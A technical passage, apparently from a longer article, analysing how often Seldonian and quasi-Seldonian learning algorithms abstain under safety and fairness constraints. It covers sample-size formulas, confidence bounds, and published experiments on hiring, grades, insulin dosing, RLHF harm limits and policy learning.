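| True harm rate | t bound, 50% abstention | t bound, 5% abstention | Hoeffding, 50% abstention | Hoeffding, 5% abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 210 | 600 | 1,000 |
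| 8% | 500 | 2,000 | 3,700 | 7,000 |
| 9% | 2,200 | 8,900 | 15,000 | 29,000 |
| 9.5% | 9,300 | 37,000 | 60,000 | 116,000 |

These counts cover only the cases used in the safety test. If the algorithm reserves 60% of its data for that test, it needs about 830 cases in total to have 500 for the test.

The margin has the largest effect because the required n grows with 1/m². A model at 9.5% has a quarter of the margin of a model at 8%, and it needs nearly nineteen times as much data. Tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises z from 1.64 to 2.33, which only doubles the 500 cases to 1,000.

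At a margin of zero, where the true harm rate is exactly 10%, n drops out of the formula. The t version then abstains 95% of the time, whether it has a thousand test cases or a million, so collecting more data for such a candidate is wasted effort. If the rate is above 10%, more data correctly push abstention towards 100%.

The test based on Hoeffding's inequality is stricter than it has to be. It returns a candidate whose harm rate is exactly at the 10% limit about 2 times in 100,000, although δ allows 5 times in 100. This extra strictness also makes it abstain more often on good candidates. With 1,000 test cases and a true harm rate of 8%, the Hoeffding version abstains about 98% of the time and the t version about 25%.

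A user can keep the exact guarantee with far fewer cases. When each case is simply harmful or harmless, an exact binomial test needs only about 600 cases to bring abstention down to 50% at a harm rate of 8%. For other bounded measurements, Thomas and colleagues suggest the empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil, which uses the sample's variance as well as the range. It would need about 2,100 cases to reach the same abstention rate at the same harm rate, compared with 3,700 for Hoeffding's inequality. Its advantage grows with the sample, and at a harm rate of 9.5% it needs less than half as many cases as Hoeffding's inequality.

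With the smallest sample that can certify a harm limit, an algorithm will often abstain even when the model meets the limit. For a 10% limit, the minimum is 29 cases. With that many, a model with a true harm rate of 8% passes an exact test only 9% of the time. A model with a rate of 2%, a fifth of the limit, passes 56% of the time, so the algorithm would still abstain on 44% of data sets.

Statisticians use the same calculation to choose the size of a medical trial. To return an acceptable candidate with probability 1 − β, the safety test needs

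n = ((z + z_β)σ/m)²,

where z_β is the 1 − β quantile of the normal distribution. For a solution rate of 80% at a harm rate of 8%, this gives about 1,140 cases. The user has to guess m and σ beforehand, and a guess that puts the harm rate at 8% when it is really 9% leaves the test with about a quarter of the data it needs.

Extra requirements can raise the abstention rate, because a candidate must pass every test. If each of five tests alone would reject a candidate on 5% of data sets, the learner abstains on between 5% and 25% of data sets, depending on how often a candidate fails several tests at once.

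The formula assumes a fixed candidate, but in practice the algorithm uses each data set to pick a new one, and the candidate's margin usually changes with the amount of data. Measuring how often whole algorithms abstain therefore requires experiments.

### Simulated job applicants

Thomas and colleagues compared the two bounds in their simulation of job applicants. They limited the gap in mean errors to 0.1, set δ to 0.05 and averaged the results over 200 trials. The Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 applicants to return a solution more often than not, while the t version needed around 10,000.

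The formula explains a ratio of this size. The limit applies to gaps in both directions, so the algorithm gives each direction half of δ, which raises z to 1.96. For a fixed candidate, Hoeffding's inequality then needs 30 times as much data as the t bound if the assumed range of the measurements is about eight standard deviations. That range is plausible. Each measurement is the difference between two applicants' prediction errors, and this difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4, while the aptitudes alone span six points.

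Pairing the applicants also uses up data. Of 10,000 applicants, the algorithm keeps 8,000 for the safety test and forms about 4,000 pairs. The allowance is then 0.04, so a line passes at least half the time only if its true gap is about 0.06 or less.

An earlier account of the simulation put the two thresholds at about 500,000 and 1,500 applicants. The figure of 1,500 is hard to reconcile with the algorithm, because at a standard deviation of 1.4 the allowance alone exceeds 0.1 unless the test has at least about 750 pairs, which takes about 1,900 applicants in all. With fewer applicants, even a line with no gap would almost always fail the test.

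Both versions met their guarantee in these trials. The Hoeffding version never returned a line that exceeded the limit, and the t version did so less than 5% of the time. The penalty methods always returned a line, and with small data sets that line often exceeded the limit, even when the penalty weight gave an average gap of about 0.1.

The quasi-Seldonian algorithms never abstained when given the real grade records of 43,302 students. The classification experiment on the same records is more informative about abstention because the researchers varied the amount of data.

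### Predicting high grades fairly

In each trial, Thomas and colleagues drew a training set from the records and measured the resulting classifier's fairness on a larger set of other students. They ran 250 trials at each data size, with δ set to 0.05, and repeated the experiment under five definitions of fairness between women and men.

| Definition | Requirement | Comparison method with code for it |
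|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | The lower rate of positive predictions is at least 80% of the higher one | Fairness Constraints, through a substitute measure |
| Demographic parity | Rates of positive predictions differ by at most 0.15 | Fairlearn |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rates differ by at most 0.2 | None |
| Predictive equality | False positive rates differ by at most 0.2 | None |
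| Equalized odds | False negative and false positive rates are both similar, with a tolerance of 0.35 | Fairlearn |

The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms returned an unfair classifier in less than 5% of trials under each of the five definitions of fairness. Ordinary classifiers, which ignore fairness, were typically unfair at every data size.

Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints did better than the ordinary classifiers but were not reliable. Some of their failures are weak evidence against the methods, because the researchers also tested them on definitions they were not built for. For example, the researchers used Fairlearn's code for equalized odds to test it on equal opportunity and predictive equality. The failures on definitions the methods were built for are stronger evidence. Fairness Constraints often violated the 80% rule when the training set was small, and Fairlearn often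 violated demographic parity.

The 80% rule is hard to optimise directly, so Fairness Constraints instead limits the covariance between a student's sex and the classifier's output. No simple formula converts one limit into the other. The researchers tried covariance limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, but a user with one small data set couldn't reliably tell which of them, if any, satisfies the rule. Fairlearn estimates how unfair its classifier might be, but doesn't use the estimate to decide whether to return it. Thomas and colleagues suggest adding that step, which would make Fairlearn part of a Seldonian algorithm.

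The low failure rates need careful interpretation because an abstention counts as a success. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee led in some cases to "low accuracy and solution rates". They plot the solution rates but don't give the numbers. They report that, with enough data, both versions of their algorithm consistently returned fair classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair.

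Some abstentions result from how the algorithm handles a ratio. Suppose a classifier predicts high grades for 50% of men and 45% of women. The ratio is 0.9, above the required 0.8. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each rate and then assumes the worst combination of the two. The classifier passes only if the intervals extend no more than 2.8 points either side of the estimates, since (0.45 − 0.028)/(0.50 + 0.028) is about 0.8. If δ is split evenly among the four ends of the intervals, the t version needs about 1,600 test cases of each sex to abstain only half the time, and the Hoeffding version needs about 2,800. A bound designed for ratios could abstain less often, because the two estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the least favourable directions at once.

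### Simulated insulin doses

Thomas and colleagues tested their reinforcement learning algorithm on a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in pre-clinical tests. Before each meal, the simulated patient injects

dose = (blood glucose − target)/CF + carbohydrates/CR.

A physician has to tune CF and CR for each patient. With a CF of 12.5 and a CR of 10, a patient who is 50 mg/dL above the target and about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrates injects 50/12.5 + 60/10 = 4 + 6 = 10 units.

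The physician in the experiment proposes a range for each setting, and the patient uses a random pair from these ranges each day. Based on the resulting records, the algorithm either switches to one of 27 smaller regions, each a quarter of the original size, or returns NSF, in which case the patient keeps the original ranges. A change must not make low blood sugar more common, with more severe episodes counting for more, and δ is 0.05.

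The algorithm made its first changes with one month of data. With five months (roughly 180 days, by the researchers' count), it changed the settings in all 200 trials. If the true failure rate had been above 1.5%, the chance of seeing no harmful change in 200 trials would have been less than 5%. In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues reported that safe changes took three to six months of data, so the timing depends on details of the set-up.

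One to five months is surprisingly little, given how much the algorithm has to prove. It checks 27 regions and also computes a bound for the current settings, so it divides δ by 28. In large samples this raises z from 1.64 to 2.91, which roughly triples the data needed. Each region also covers only a quarter of the original range, so only about 19 of the first 75 days provide direct evidence about any one region. A t-test on so few days is a rough approximation, and support for the guarantee in this experiment comes as much from the simulated results as from the theory.

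The researchers recovered some of the loss by reducing σ. They used a second, inaccurate simulator to predict how each day would go and corrected the estimates for the predictable part. Choosing treatments with this simulator would have been dangerous, because the settings that look best in it cause frequent low blood sugar, but it was still useful for removing noise. Without it, the algorithm made harmful changes more often, though still in well under 5% of trials.

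The comparison algorithm, which had no constraint, began making safe choices at least 95% of the time at roughly 75 days. The Seldonian algorithm started to return solutions frequently at about the same time, so the safety test caused little delay in this case. With the test, the user could also tell when the data were sufficient, which was not possible with the comparison algorithm.

Further experiments, with 32 trials each, changed the requirement. The algorithm needed more data when it had to limit the fraction of the day a patient spent with low blood sugar. The researchers attribute this to a sparser signal. The original measure registers any reading below the target, while the new one is zero unless blood sugar drops to 70 mg/dL, so most readings don't help show which region is better.

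With a limit on time with *high* blood sugar, the algorithm returned NSF in all 32 trials. Abstaining was correct, because the researchers checked all 27 regions and each either broke this limit or worsened the main objective, which penalises low blood sugar about twice as heavily as high. But the 32 abstentions are weak evidence about δ, because an algorithm that wrongly returned a region 5% of the time would still abstain in every trial in about one experiment in five.

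In another experiment, the physician's ranges were poor and caused both high and low blood sugar. The algorithm needed little data to find improvements in both, and no harmful change occurred. This fits the formula, because when the requirement is only to do no worse than the baseline, the margin is the improvement over the baseline. An algorithm therefore abstains least when the baseline is bad.

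The researchers also ran the tests on all ten adults in the simulator. The probability of a harmful change remained well below 5% for each patient and each requirement. The solution rate varied much more between patients. Under the limit on high blood sugar, the algorithm typically returned NSF for eight of the ten, because the main objective could not improve within the limit. An average solution rate over all ten would not have shown that the algorithm rarely found a solution for most of them.

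### Language models

Chittepu and colleagues applied the safety test to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models on people's judgements of their answers. They use existing data in which people compared pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harm, and train one scoring model on each set of judgements. The language model then learns to give answers that score high on helpfulness, while the average harm score must stay below a threshold τ.

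During training, the algorithm requires

average harm score + K × (standard deviation of harm scores) ≤ τ.

The multiplier K combines two allowances for chance, one for the small batch of answers the algorithm sees at each step and one for the later safety test. The researchers multiply the first by 4 and the second by 2. After training, the safety test applies the ordinary t bound to prompts not used in training.

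In each of the 30 runs that produced no unsafe model, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts. Every candidate passed its safety test, which would suggest a solution rate of at least 90% if the runs were independent.

The formula shows why the algorithm never abstained. If each batch contains 128 answers, 32 on each of the four processors the researchers used, and the safety test has 4,000 prompts, then K is about 0.5. A model that meets the training requirement therefore lies half a standard deviation inside the threshold, while passing the safety test requires a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations. Even a test with 100 prompts would reject such a model only about one time in 10,000.

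The experiment is therefore good evidence that cautious training can make abstention rare, but it reveals little about the safety test. The test rejected nothing, so removing it would have left all 30 results unchanged. A harder threshold or a smaller multiplier would have shown whether the test rejects unsafe models when training produces them.

A second experiment came closer to this. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model at thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, where lower is stricter, using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. Their method produced a safe model at every threshold. Safe RLHF, an earlier method with a similar constraint but no allowance for chance and no safety test, produced unsafe models at −9 and −12. However, one run per threshold is too few to estimate a solution rate, and the published results show only whether each model was safe,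 not whether it passed the safety test.

The large margin did not obviously make the models less useful. On 100 new prompts, an OpenAI model acting as judge rated the 3-billion-parameter model's answers more helpful than those from Safe RLHF in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated them more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. The sample is small, the judge is itself a language model, and the test compares two trained models rather than many runs of each method.

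### Harder guarantees and cheaper data

Chittepu and colleagues use the same design as several earlier algorithms. RobinHood, by Metevier and colleagues (2019), learns fair rules for choosing actions from past records. Giguere and colleagues (2022) extended the guarantees to populations whose make-up changes after training, and Weber and colleagues (2022) extended them to the delayed effects of decisions. Judging from the formula, both extensions should increase the abstention rate for a given amount of data. A guarantee that must hold for several possible populations has to use the smallest margin among them. For delayed effects, the algorithm must judge new decisions from the results of old ones, which tends to raise σ.

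A simulator can make the opposite change by supplying as many test cases as the user can run. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) uses one to train controllers for simulated robots. Its algorithm searches for a good policy by randomly changing a neural network's weights, then tests the policy on randomly drawn scenarios. If the policy violates the requirement in any of them, the algorithm adds those scenarios to the search and tries again. It stops when it can certify, with confidence 1 − δ, that the probability of a violation is at most ε.

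Rejections are likely in such a loop even when the policy is good. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a test that tolerates no violations needs 299 scenarios. A policy that fails in one scenario in a thousand, a tenth of the allowed rate, would be rejected 26% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a policy needs a failure rate nearly sixty times lower than the limit.

With a simulator, a rejection leads to more computation instead of leaving the user with the baseline. Curcio and colleagues report that the extra computation is manageable, and their policies include one certified to keep a simulated humanoid from falling, which is a difficult standard task. But the loop needs a time limit in case no policy can meet the requirement, and running out of time is the same as returning NSF. The certificate also covers only the scenarios that the simulator can generate, and a clinic or an employer rarely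 has a simulator accurate enough to replace real test cases.

### Published solution rates

The table below gives the solution rates from experiments by Thomas and colleagues and by Chittepu and colleagues. The algorithms' designers ran all the experiments and chose the tasks, limits and data sizes, so the rates show what is achievable rather than what a new user should expect. "Over 50%" marks the data size at which an algorithm began to return a solution more than half the time.

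| Task and bound | Data | δ | Trials | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicants, Hoeffding | About 300,000 applicants | 0.05 | 200 | Over 50% |
| Job applicants, t | About 10,000 applicants | 0.05 | 200 | Over 50% |
| Grade regression, t | 43,302 students | 0.05 | 43,303 | 100% |
| Grade classification, both bounds | Several sizes | 0.05 | 250 per size | Plotted, without printed numbers |
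| Insulin, limit on low blood sugar, t | 1 month | 0.05 | 200 | Above 0%, exact figure only plotted |
| Insulin, limit on low blood sugar, t | 5 months or more | 0.05 | 200 | 100% |
| Insulin, limit on high blood sugar, t | Up to 1 year | 0.05 | 32 | 0% |
| Language model, 1.5 billion parameters, t | 1,000 training prompts | 0.1 | 30 | 100% |
| Language model, 3 billion parameters, t | 72,000 training and 4,000 test prompts | 0.1 | 1 per threshold | Not reported |

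## Why asking for good performance makes abstention more frequent

A Seldonian algorithm searches for the solution with the highest estimated f among those predicted to pass the safety test. Where f and g conflict, that solution is the one with the least margin. It is therefore more likely to fail the test than a fixed candidate well inside the limit, which passes almost every time once data are plentiful.

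Suppose a company can set how readily its model answers medical questions. Answering more of them makes the model more useful but also more harmful, and the limit on harmful answers is 10%. If usefulness did not count, the company could easily pass the safety test by having the model decline every medical question. An algorithm that maximises usefulness instead raises the setting until the predicted bound on the harm rate reaches 10%. With δ = 0.05 and the usual doubled allowance, it stops at an observed harm rate of about 7.3% with 1,000 safety-test cases and 9.7% with 100,000. The extra data do not make the test easier to pass because the algorithm moves closer to the limit as the data increase.

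This does not happen when f and g agree. In the insulin experiment by Thomas and colleagues, for example, the starting settings were poor, and the same change could reduce both high and low blood sugar.

### A solution rate that stops at 80%

*Plotting*, a page of UMass' Seldonian tutorial, describes an experiment in which the objective directly conflicts with a constraint. The algorithm fits a line to simulated data and tries to minimise the mean squared error. One constraint requires that error to be at most 2.0, and another requires it to be at least 1.25. Nobody would want the lower limit in practice, but it makes the example easy to analyse because any reduction in the error brings it closer to that limit by the same amount.

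Each constraint has a δ of 0.1. UMass ran 1,000 trials at each data size, starting at 32 points and doubling up to 65,536, and measured the true error of the resulting lines on millions of new points. With the smallest data sets, the algorithm never returned a line. As the data grew, the solution rate rose, then levelled off at around 80%. The error of the returned lines started near the middle of the permitted range and fell towards 1.25. The algorithm broke a constraint in at most 0.5% of trials, far below the 10% allowed. Ordinary least squares always returned a line, but the line's error was frequently below the lower limit.

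The algorithm abstains on small data sets because the allowances for the two constraints are too large. If the prediction errors are roughly normal with a mean of zero, the standard deviation of the squared error is about 1.4 times its mean. With fewer than about 100 points, 60% of them in the safety test, the allowances then fill the whole gap between 1.25 and 2.0, so hardly any line can pass both tests. The plateau is more surprising, since a user would expect the last 20% of abstentions to disappear as the data accumulate.

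### Where the plateau comes from

The tutorial does not explain the plateau. The calculation below, which is not from the tutorial, reproduces it using a normal approximation for large samples.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of cases in D₁ and D₂, and let σ be the standard deviation of one measurement of g. The safety test adds an allowance of

A = zσ/√n₂

to the average of g on D₂, where z is again the 1 − δ quantile of the normal distribution. Candidate selection adds c times this allowance to the average on D₁. The code in UMass' *Candidate Selection* uses c = 2. Since a lower squared error is always better, the search goes as far as this condition permits and stops where

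average of g on D₁ = −cA.

Two sampling errors now come in. The candidate's true g differs from its average on D₁ by an error with standard deviation σ/√n₁. The average on D₂ differs from the true g by a second, independent error with standard deviation σ/√n₂. The candidate passes if its average on D₂ is at most −A, which happens when the two errors add up to no more than (c − 1)A. Their sum has a standard deviation of σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), so

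solution rate ≈ Φ((c − 1)z/√(1 + n₂/n₁)).

This formula depends only on the ratio of n₂ to n₁, so adding data at the same ratio doesn't change the chance of passing. With sixteen times as many cases, for example, the sampling errors and the margin both shrink to a quarter.

For the tutorial, z is 1.28 and the 40/60 split makes n₂/n₁ equal to 1.5. With c = 2, the formula gives Φ(0.81), or 79%. The table shows the results for other multipliers, along with the average squared error of the returned lines if prediction errors are normal. The lowest average squared error permitted is 1.25.

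| c | Solution rate | Squared error, 4,096 points | Squared error, 65,536 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 79% | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 99% | 1.46 | 1.30 |

With c = 1, the algorithm picks a candidate that it expects to score exactly the pass mark, so the candidate fails half the time, whatever the value of δ. Raising c from 2 to 4 would cut abstention from 21% to about 1%. It would also add 0.10 to the squared error with 4,096 points but only 0.02 with 65,536, so with large data sets UMass could have avoided nearly all the abstentions with little extra error.

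By the same calculation, more than nine in ten of those abstentions reject an acceptable line when c = 2, because the candidate truly meets the lower limit 98% of the time. The chance of returning an unacceptable line is about 0.1%. The tutorial's peak of 0.5% is higher, perhaps because the approximation is poor for the smaller samples.

Other problems may have a lower plateau. In the tutorial, all lines with the same squared error on D₁ are equally good, so the search does not favor lines that look better on D₁ than they are. When f and g measure different things and Θ is large, the search overfits D₁, and its candidates fail more often than the formula predicts.

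### Margins that shrink more slowly

UMass calls an algorithm consistent if its solution rate tends to 100% as the data grow, provided that some solution satisfies every constraint strictly. UMass leaves open whether the tutorial's algorithm is consistent, even if its search always finds the best candidate. The calculation suggests that it is not, because the solution rate tends to 79% even though the tutorial has many lines strictly between the two limits. A proof would have to show that the normal approximation becomes accurate enough as the data grow.

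The tutorial also reports a consistency theorem for RobinHood, a similar algorithm that Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*. If there is a solution θ with gᵢ(θ) < 0 for every constraint i, then

Pr(the algorithm returns a solution) → 1 as the amount of data tends to infinity.

The strict inequality matters because, if the safest available solution has g exactly equal to 0, a Seldonian algorithm can return a solution with probability at most about δ. At any given sample size, there are other populations that look almost the same in the data but in which every solution has g slightly above 0. The algorithm may return a solution in those populations with probability at most δ, so it can hardly do so more often in the original one.

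An algorithm like the tutorial's could become consistent by letting its margin shrink more slowly than the sampling error. If candidate selection aims for a margin m instead of cA, the solution rate is approximately

Φ((m√n₂/σ − z)/√(1 + n₂/n₁)).

If m is proportional to 1/√n₂, m√n₂ is constant and the rate levels off. If m is instead proportional to n₂^(−1/4), m√n₂ grows without limit and the rate tends to 100%. The margin still tends to zero, and so does the loss of performance, but more slowly than in the first case.

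In the tutorial, this would mean doubling c each time the data increase sixteenfold. Starting from c = 2 with 1,000 points, the algorithm would use c = 4 with 16,000. Abstention would fall from 21% to about 1%, and the average error of the returned lines would fall from 1.50 to 1.35. With c fixed at 2, the error would fall to about 1.31. A designer could also aim for a fixed margin, such as an error of 1.35 at every sample size, but would then permanently give up 0.1 in error.

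Consistency describes what happens with unlimited data, so a user with a finite data set may still lose a lot. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) criticizes RobinHood's search method and high-probability guarantee for making it hard to scale to large, high-dimensional data, and says they could lead to severe trade-offs between performance and fairness. This criticism comes from a review of earlier work, not from a comparison. It is plausible, though, because a search over more parameters overfits D₁ more and so needs a larger margin.

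### Promising safety and performance together

A user might want two guarantees at a given sample size: that the returned solution meets the requirement, and that it is nearly as good as the best solution that does. For Neyman-Pearson classification, Cannon and colleagues (2002) bounded both kinds of error, but only by letting the more serious one exceed its limit α by a small tolerance. In *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, Rigollet and Tong (2011) required that error to stay at or below α and proved that the second guarantee can then be impossible.

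In their counterexample, put in medical terms, a test gives each person a number between 0 and 1. The numbers are spread evenly, for cancer patients and healthy people alike. The learner combines two rules by weighted vote:

- Rule A calls nobody healthy.
- Rule B calls a person healthy if the number is at most α.

The vote always gives the same result as the rule with more weight. With α = 10%, rule B wrongly clears exactly 10% of the cancer patients, which is allowed, and correctly clears 10% of the healthy people. If the learner keeps even a small margin below 10%, it can only use rule A. The share of healthy people with a false alarm then rises from 90% to 100%, and it stays there however many patients the learner has seen, even if it knows the exact distribution.

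The example is contrived, since the test result contains no information about cancer, but the difficulty it shows is real. The next solution inside the limit may be much worse than the one on it. The same difficulty can make a Seldonian algorithm abstain. If rule B were the only rule available, the safety test would nearly always reject it, because its margin would be zero.

Rigollet and Tong avoid the problem by making the trade-off smooth. They replace the count of errors with a convex surrogate φ, a continuous penalty that is never smaller than the error it stands for. The learner again combines simple classifiers, but now even a small change in the weights changes the penalty only a little. Suppose some combination has a serious error, measured by φ, of α − ν₀, so that ν₀ is the slack in the problem. Tightening the limit by ν then raises the lowest achievable value of the other error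 by at most

φ(1)·ν/(ν₀ − ν).

The loss in performance is limited because the learner can mix the best classifier under the original limit with some of the safest one. Adding a little of the safest classifier makes the mixture a little safer and, because φ is convex, only a little worse. With less slack, the learner has to add more of the safest classifier to gain the same amount of safety.

Their algorithm tightens the limit from α to α − κ/√n, where n is the number of cases in the class that the limit protects, and

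κ = 4√2·L·√(ln(2M/δ)).

M is the number of simple classifiers and L is the steepest slope of φ. The algorithm meets the original limit, and its excess in the other error is at most

4φ(1)κ/(ν₀√n) + 2κ/√n′,

where n′ is the number of cases in the other class. Both statements hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ, once n is large enough. For a given excess, n has to grow with 1/ν₀², so half the slack requires four times as many cases.

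With 100 simple classifiers, δ = 0.05, α = 10%, the common penalty φ(x) = 1 + x and the full 10% of slack, bringing the first term down to 0.1 would take about 170 million cancer patients. With fewer than about 26,500, the tightened limit is below zero, so no classifier can meet it and the algorithm must abstain. The threshold method of Tong, Feng and Li needs only 29 patients for the same limit, but it adjusts a single classifier trained on other data and does not guarantee a nearly optimal result.

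Much of that requirement comes from loose constants, but the dependence on slack is real, as a small example shows. Suppose a company knows that 8% of its current model's answers are harmful. It has a more useful new model and wants to send as many questions to it as the 10% limit allows. If the new model's harm rate is 12%, the company can send it at most 50% of questions. If the rate is 12.45%, the maximum falls to just below 45%.

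The company wants to promise that the limit holds and that the share is within five percentage points of the best permitted share, each with 95% probability. To do so, it must distinguish a harm rate of 12% from one of 12.45%, which takes about 57,000 test cases. No algorithm can keep both promises with substantially fewer, because any algorithm that did could also be used to distinguish the two rates. If the current model's rate were 9% and the new one's were 11%, the slack would be half as large. The best share would still be 50%, but the company would have to distinguish 11% from 11.23%, which takes about 200,000 cases.

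The company needed test cases of the new model only because it also promised good performance. If it had promised only to respect the limit, it could have kept the current model.

### Putting a price on abstention

Because f rates whole algorithms in the framework of Thomas and colleagues, it can take account of how often an algorithm abstains. When a user returns to a baseline after NSF, a natural choice is

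f(a) = solution rate × average value of the returned solutions + abstention rate × value of the baseline.

Under this formula, an algorithm that always abstains has the same value as the baseline. Any other algorithm improves on the baseline by its solution rate times the average gain from the solutions it returns.

Users can apply the formula to decide how cautious candidate selection should be. Suppose a user of the tutorial's algorithm already has an acceptable line with a squared error of 1.6. The table gives the user's average error, counting each abstention as 1.6.

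| c | 4,096 points | 65,536 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 1.30 |

With 4,096 points, UMass's multiplier of 2 is about right. With 65,536, a multiplier of 3 or 4 is better, since the extra margin lowers performance by only one or two hundredths, while each abstention lowers it by about 0.3. Keeping the multiplier fixed at 2 therefore leaves too little margin on large data sets, even for a user who cares only about average performance.

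A better baseline changes which multiplier is best. If the user's current line has an error of 1.35, the best of the four multipliers with 4,096 points is c = 1, with an average error of 1.34 compared with 1.36 for c = 2. The algorithm then abstains half the time, but this makes little difference to the user because the baseline is almost as good as what the algorithm would have returned. So a 50% abstention rate can be sensible or seriously wasteful, depending on the baseline.

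Changing c does not affect the guarantee as long as the designer chooses it without looking at D₂. Choosing a good value this way is hard because the best c depends on the solution rate, which depends on the unknown distribution. Designers can try several values on simulated problems or on parts of D₁, as the makers of these algorithms have done informally with their multipliers.

The formula also assumes that someone can put a value on the baseline. A user with no baseline must decide what value to give to having no solution. If the fallback does harm, that harm belongs in g(NSF). Subtracting it only from f turns the requirement back into a penalty.

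### Tighter bounds and better splits

A tighter confidence bound reduces abstention for a fixed candidate. At the edge of the constraint, it may increase abstention, because the algorithm also uses the bound to choose its candidate and so chooses one closer to the limit.

Suppose the limit on harmful answers is 10% and δ is 0.1. Near the limit, the t bound's allowance is 1.28 standard errors and Hoeffding's is 3.58. Substituting these for z in the plateau formula, with c = 2 and a 40/60 split, gives a solution rate of 79% with the t bound and 99% with Hoeffding's inequality. The looser bound leads to fewer abstentions because its candidates lie 2.8 times as far inside the limit, but those candidates also perform worse.

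This does not make Hoeffding's inequality preferable. If the t version aimed for the same large margin, it would abstain only about once in 10,000 data sets, compared with about once in 80 for the Hoeffding version. A tighter bound lets the designer improve performance or raise the solution rate. An algorithm that always doubles the allowance uses all of this benefit to improve performance once data are plentiful. With small data sets the choice does not arise, because a loose bound may leave no candidate that could pass.

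Changing the split does little to raise the solution rate. With the margin fixed at the one the tutorial's algorithm aims for, the rate is 77% when half the data is in the safety test, 79% with three-fifths and 77% with four-fifths. It peaks at about two-thirds, less than half a percentage point above the rate for UMass's split. The rate drops sharply only when the test set is very small, falling to 57% with one-fifth of the data.

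### Choosing and testing on the same data

Since a better split gains little, some researchers have tried to avoid splitting the data at all. The simplest way is to use a bound that holds for every solution at once, so that the algorithm can search and test on the same cases. Rigollet and Tong do this, which is why their κ is large. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that maximises such a bound directly, without held-out data or settings to tune. Bounds of this type widen as the new policy moves away from a reference policy, which can be the decision system already in use. The method can therefore certify an improvement most easily when the new policy is close to that system.

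Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, take a different approach, based on algorithmic stability. SNPL stands for "safe noisy policy learning". It starts with a finite list of policies and several requirements, each relative to a baseline policy, and proceeds in four steps:

1. For each policy, it computes a lower confidence bound on how far the policy clears each requirement, and takes the smallest of these bounds.
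2. It adds random noise to that number and to the pass mark of zero. It keeps the policy if the noisy number is above the noisy mark, and stops once it has kept a set number of policies.
3. It recomputes the bounds for the policies it has kept, using all the data and a slightly stricter error level.
4. Among the policies whose bounds are all above zero, it returns the one that looks best on the main objective. If there are none, it returns the baseline.

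The noise makes the selection ε-stable, meaning that replacing any single record changes the probability of any selection by a factor of at most e^ε. Computer scientists developed this idea for differential privacy, where it prevents an output from revealing one person's data. Here it limits how much the selection can depend on chance features of the sample, so the same sample can still be used for the test.

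The stricter error level in the third step is

δ′ = (δ − η)·exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n·ln(2/η)/2)),

where η is a small number chosen to make δ′ as large as possible. In their experiments, Cho and colleagues set ε to 0.1/√n and the tolerated error to 0.1. The sample size then cancels out and δ′ is about 0.081, so reusing the data costs roughly a fifth of the error the user was willing to accept.

Testing every policy on the list requires a much larger allowance. With 2,949 policies and two requirements, dividing the error equally among all the tests gives an allowance of about 4.15 standard errors. SNPL kept at most ten policies, for which the same method gives about 2.65. SNPL must also allow for the noise it adds, but that noise shrinks as the data grow.

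Cho and colleagues tried SNPL on a randomised text-message experiment at a large consumer technology company. The policy, which decides which treatment each user gets, had to increase the share of users who stay with the service without raising the cost of messages by more than 50%. They drew repeated samples from about 13,000 records and ran each method 300 times at each sample size. For comparison, they split the data in three different proportions and tested the whole list with a correction.

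With 12,000 records and bounds that hold at every sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, compared with 34% for the best of the other methods. Counting an abstention as zero gain, SNPL's average gain over the baseline was 150% larger than the best alternative's. With approximate bounds for large samples, SNPL's lead was smaller, about 30 percentage points in solution rate at 1,000 records. At 4,000 records, testing the whole list gave a larger average gain than SNPL.

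None of the policies SNPL returned broke a requirement. Data splitting was less reliable with the approximate bounds when there were 500 records or fewer. In the worst case, 44% of the new policies it returned were unacceptable. This percentage excludes runs that returned no new policy.

The text-message data suit SNPL because the effects are tiny compared with the noise, so a policy that looks safe on one half of the records often looks unsafe on the other. The same two sampling errors, one from each half, produce the plateau in the tutorial. SNPL uses one sample both to choose a policy and to test it, so the policy no longer has to pass a test on a second, independent sample.

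SNPL still required some data splitting, however. In the full experiment, the researchers used most of the roughly 1.2 million records to build the list of 2,949 policies and could not reuse them for the safety test. A designer training a neural network this way would also need separate data to reduce the infinite set of possible weights to a finite list.

The results also reversed in a simulated problem with stronger effects. With 1,000 records and a list of 2,500 policies, the solution rates were as follows.

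| Method | Solution rate |
|---|---|
| Testing the whole list with a correction | 54% |
| Splitting, 25% of data for selection | 51% |
| Splitting, 50% for selection | 40% |
| Splitting, 75% for selection | 21% |
| SNPL | 20% |

Cutting the list to 500 policies raised the first figure to 63% and left SNPL at 19%. Cho and colleagues say they designed SNPL for long lists and noisy data, and that its settings need more work for other problems. A user would need to know roughly how noisy the problem is before choosing a method, because running all five and keeping whichever returns a policy would break the guarantee.

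Much of the difference between the three splits probably comes from the margin, so it is weaker evidence for a large test set than it appears. In this experiment, the splitting method calculated the allowance it used during selection from the size of the selection set. With 25% of the data for selection, a candidate had to clear an allowance about 1.7 times as large as the one in the later test. With 50% the two allowances were equal, and with 75% the first was about 0.6 times the second. Changing the split therefore in effect lowered c from 1.7 to 0.6, and the solution rate fell with it.

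## What to do after an abstention

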